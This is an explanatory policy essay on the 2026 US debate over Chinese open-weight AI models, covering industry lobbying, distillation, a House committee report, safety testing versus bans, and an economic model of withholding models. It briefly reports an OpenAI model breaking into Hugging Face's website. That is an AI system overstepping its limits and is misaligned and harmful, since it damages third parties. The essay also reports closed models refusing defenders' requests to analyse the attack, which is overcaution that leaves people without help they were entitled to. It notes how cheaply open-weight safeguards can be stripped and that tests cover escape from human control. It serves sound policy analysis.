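Unlike a ban, a testing requirement would also apply to Anthropic's own models, which would have to pass. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without either provision.

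### What the industry letter asked for

AI companies began signing the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026) on July 24, and it had 235 signatories by August 2 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories argue that open weights spare companies from paying frontier-model prices for every task, increase competition, and give customers control over their own data.

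The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. They oppose a ban because they think defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation as an ordinary technique and want narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying.

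Amodei agreed with much of this, but not with the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he said a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence could take years to develop and deliver.

Two incidents in 2026 show that open-weight models can help both defenders and attackers, though they don't show which side gains more. After an OpenAI model broke into the website Hugging Face, the site's staff asked closed models to analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests as hacking. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own computers, according to Just Security. In South Korea, several large banks and other financial institutions were hacked within days of each other that autumn. The House Homeland Security Committee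 cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

The companies also disagree about when the government should act. The letter calls for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for harm is riskier with open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

The letter's proposals would probably increase the number of followers, because cheaper computing power would let more companies train models. The added competition would continue to hold down the leaders' profits.

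### Who earns money from open models?

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, partly by designing their own chips, so users of open models could become Nvidia's main customers. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services.

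Companies that build products with AI models want the models to be cheap. The president of Replit, a programming platform that signed the letter, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". DoorDash, which uses Chinese models, also signed. In a separate appeal, nearly 200 startups warned that a ban would put hundreds of startups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*).

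OpenAI had signed the letter, but The New York Times reported that it and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, according to The Decoder. An anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI developers or their allies had brought the administration an idea for banning open models. Axios did not name the developers.

OpenAI told the Times that open and closed models both have a role. It called Chinese progress a reason for a national framework, not an argument against openness. Anthropic declined to comment, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, though Amodei had already denied that the company ever advocated a ban.

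The reports and the replies could both be true. The letter never mentions China, so a company could sign it and still want limits on Chinese models. Anthropic openly asks for policies to deter distillation, which could range from closing fraudulent accounts to banning the models that distillers train. Just Security expects a ban and calls it an indirect way of eliminating Anthropic's main open competitors. Just Security would rather send Anthropic's complaint to the International Trade Commission, where Anthropic would have to present evidence. The commission is an American agency that can block imports that infringe on intellectual property.

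### Does a commercial interest make an argument wrong?

Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, described the dispute to the Times as a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money. But a company's argument can be correct even if the company profits from it. A shortage of chips slows Chinese developers whether or not Anthropic benefits, and GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face whether or not Nvidia sells more chips as a result. Companies on both sides have billions of dollars at stake, so dismissing every interested party would exclude almost everyone in the debate.

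A company's interest matters more when outsiders have to take its word for something, such as the number of distillation attempts it has detected, than when it admits something that hurts its case. Amodei's statement that a ban would shield Anthropic from competition is such an admission, as is the letter's statement that developers can't control weights after release.

### Could protection weaken security?

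A ban could also give a leading developer less reason to block distillers, competitors that train their models on its model's answers. Suppose blocking them costs the developer $200 million a year, but without it a follower would learn enough to take $500 million of the developer's sales, $350 million of them in the United States. Blocking then leaves the developer $300 million better off. If a ban on the follower's models already protected the U.S. sales, blocking would save only the other $150 million, which is less than it costs.

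If the government bans the follower's model in the United States, the developer risks only its $150 million in foreign sales. It then saves $50 million by leaving its service open to distillers. The follower will train a better model, which criminals and foreign armies can use despite the ban.

A developer also has more reason to prevent break-ins if customers will leave for a rival afterwards, and a ban removes some of the rivals. This effect was probably small in 2026, because dissatisfied customers could still switch between several American closed models. Anthropic, which had no such ban to protect it, accepted lower revenue to block distillers that autumn. There is no example of a developer that relaxed its security because a government protected it.

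### What the House committees recommended

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had spent seven months examining Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. They asked, among other things, whether American policy leaves companies to choose between expensive closed American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

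They concluded that companies adopt Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. They found no American open-weight model that was competitive on price and performance. They also described the Chinese releases as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and said that state funds help developers bear heavy losses.

The report contains 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several of them:

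- Start an American open-weight AI initiative.
- Create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.
- Bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.
- Test Chinese models systematically.

The limits on use would cost Chinese developers little at first. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, where one assistant handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. If Airbnb stopped using Qwen, Alibaba would lose a prominent user but no sales, so it would have almost as much reason to train its next model. That could change, because the committees found that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

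Leading American developers would not necessarily gain the customers that Chinese models lost. In the earlier example, a $2.6 billion upgrade brought in $2.88 billion under a ban and $2.40 billion when a better free Chinese model appeared on day 120. If an equally good American free model appeared that day, the upgrade would still bring in $2.40 billion, even if nobody could use the Chinese one. If the American model arrived on day 60, the figure would fall to $2.28 billion. An American initiative that produced such a model that early would therefore discourage this upgrade more than the Chinese model does.

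The proposals would mainly help Nvidia and American open-weight developers such as Reflection AI. Lawmakers have no models to sell, but the two Republican chairmen want American companies to win the market, whether or not this makes AI safer. According to the Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, they warned that China's position threatens American economic security.

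Their approach was becoming common in Washington. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026). After the industry protested, the White House also turned to making American models more competitive.

### How a test differs from a ban

Just Security proposes that the government let any model onto the American market if it passes tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control. The same tests would apply to open and closed models from every country. They would give every developer a reason to be careful, because a model that failed would be kept off the market, whereas a ban removes one competitor and leaves the others free to be careless.

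The earlier two-developer game, in which both developers go fast, shows the difference. Suppose every careful model passes a new safety test, some fast ones fail, and a developer whose model fails gets nothing.

| | Payoff for being careful | Payoff for going fast, no test | Payoff for going fast if the test catches 60% of fast models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival is careful | 49 | 72 | 28.8 |
| Rival goes fast | 19.6 | 45 | 18 |

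With this test, both leading developers do better by being careful whatever the other does, and the chance of disaster falls from 10% to 2%. The test has to catch more than 32% of fast models before caution is the better choice against a careful rival, and more than 56% before it is the better choice against a fast one. Banning a weak third developer left both leaders going fast.

The penalty for failing matters as much as the test's accuracy. Developers can often repair a model and submit it again, so failing may only delay them. If developers who failed lost half the prize instead of all of it, the test would have to catch more than 64% of fast models to make caution worthwhile against a careful rival. Against a fast rival, even a perfect test would not make caution worthwhile.

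A test before release, like a control on sales, comes after the training run, so it would have little effect on a developer that mainly wants the model for its own research. But a developer that wants to sell the model and expects a strict test has a reason to train it more carefully.

A test required of every developer takes a larger share of revenue from models that earn less. If testing costs $20 million per model, that is 1% of revenue for a model that earns $2 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. This is why critics such as Sacks fear that safety rules will entrench the largest companies. Amodei favours exempting less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. This exemption would help small developers but not Moonshot or Z.ai.

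The effect of testing would also depend on who ran the tests. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body under government supervision, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Under the proposed Great American AI Act, a government centre would manage a network of approved auditors. Just Security would prefer an international agency, because China might refuse to submit its models to an American one. Amodei also thinks testing has to be global to work.

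### Testing a model that nobody can recall

The House Homeland Security Committee estimated that removing the safeguards from a recent Z.ai open-weight model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing power. A realistic test of an open-weight model therefore has to measure what it can do without safeguards.

As a result, a closed model could pass while an equally capable open-weight one failed. Applying the same rule to both would in practice forbid developers from publishing the weights of highly capable models. Such a rule would still differ from a ban on Chinese models, because Meta would face the same limit as Moonshot, and less capable open models could stay on the market.

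Just Security also proposes that regulators withdraw a model if later tests reveal a flaw. Withdrawing an open-weight model wouldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded, so most of its testing would have to happen before release.

A follower that expects its model to fail could keep the weights private and sell access instead. It could also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that users have less to unlock. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

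This shows that a follower will sometimes give up some capability for safety, even without a law. But the model's predecessor had scored only 33%, so removing the material reduced Moonshot's improvement by about a sixth. Even without the material, K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's cyber tests. Removing material about attacks probably could never have reduced the model's hacking ability much further, because hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot had every reason to keep.

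Filtering may work better for biology, where an attacker needs more specialised knowledge. Developers could also confine dangerous abilities to separate parts of a model and leave those parts out when they publish the weights. Anthropic has worked on this with AE Studio, a technology company, but so far researchers have shown it only at small scale.

### A Chinese framework for open weights

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published guidance for developers of the most capable open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers sort models into three zones.

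| Zone | Risk, including from modified versions | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable | Publish the weights with documentation and watch for problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable with safeguards | Restrict access or release the model in stages |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release and reassess the model |

To choose a zone, the developer should try to make the model as dangerous as a skilled attacker could, for example by training it further on harmful tasks. Auditors should have full access to the weights. Limits should be stricter for open-weight models than for closed ones, because more people can misuse open-weight models and the developer can't monitor their use.

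Tse and colleagues consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data one of the most durable defences. Models that never learned this material resist harmful retraining much better than models whose developers tried to suppress it afterwards. But users can still give a model the missing information through a search tool, and researchers don't yet know exactly which training material produces which abilities.

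Z.ai had already released GLM-5.3 in stages. It let approved security partners test the model first, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Releasing in stages gives defenders time to prepare and also lengthens the leaders' head start over open-weight models.

The framework is guidance, with no penalty for ignoring it, and Z.ai helped write standards for its own products. Under the framework, developers should measure how much danger a model adds to what is already available. This particularly suits developers behind the frontier, because a model well below it needs only light checks. But if several developers each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look harmless while the total danger grows. Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers regularly review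 the combined effect.

### Who does withholding a model delay?

All these proposals assume that holding back a dangerous model gives defenders time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses an economic model to ask when this is true. A developer already has a powerful AI model that could help both attackers and defenders. Three groups want to use it:

- **Sophisticated attackers**, such as states and organised criminals, can steal the model, distil it or find a substitute.
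- **Opportunistic attackers** mostly need something free and easy to use.
- **Defenders** include many small organisations with few ways to get a substitute.

If the developer withholds the model, sophisticated attackers and defenders each have a constant chance of finding a substitute each month. In Commey's main case, attackers take about 13 months on average to find one, and defenders take about 17. After one year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders have a substitute. Publishing the weights at the start would raise both figures to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders.

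Commey's main result is that when sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding a model gives those attackers more time with the capability than it gives defenders. Publishing isn't necessarily better, because it adds more to attackers' capability than to defenders' if the model is twice as useful for attack as for defence. Opportunistic attackers would otherwise have almost no substitute, so publication gives them nearly the whole capability.

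A developer can also give selected defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In the main case, a defender takes about five months on average to put protection in place. Its chance of finishing before attackers find a substitute and before a general release is 32% with a two-month head start and 70% with a one-year head start. If defenders took two years on average and attackers found a substitute in three months, the chance would be only 11% even with a one-year head start.

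Commey scores four policies by adding up their benefits and harms, and a higher score is better. The last column shows how often each policy scored highest when Commey varied 13 of the assumptions in 2,048 combinations.

| Policy | Score in the main case | Share of combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then published weights | −1.07 | 31.3% |
| Weights published at once, with safeguards | −1.11 | 43.6% |
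| Access only through the developer | −1.46 | 18.3% |
| Weights published at once, with minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 6.8% |

Commey chose the numbers as illustrations, so the shares are not probabilities. The results also change a lot with the ranges. Access only through the developer is best in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges are narrow and 32.3% when they are wide. The safeguards do well because they deter many opportunistic attackers, even though sophisticated ones can remove them.

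In this model, Anthropic's proposals look more consistent together than they do when considered separately. Withholding a dangerous model achieves more when chip controls and action against distillation make it harder for sophisticated attackers to get a substitute for it. Each strong open-weight release has the opposite effect because it can give everyone a substitute for the models that closed developers withhold.

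The model starts after training, so it doesn't show how each policy would affect the decision to start another training run. But Commey discusses why a developer's choice may differ from what is best for society. A closed developer earns subscription revenue from controlling access, whether or not this delays attackers, so it may withhold too much. A company that publishes weights to attract users or undercut a competitor may release too much, because other people bear most of the harm from misuse.
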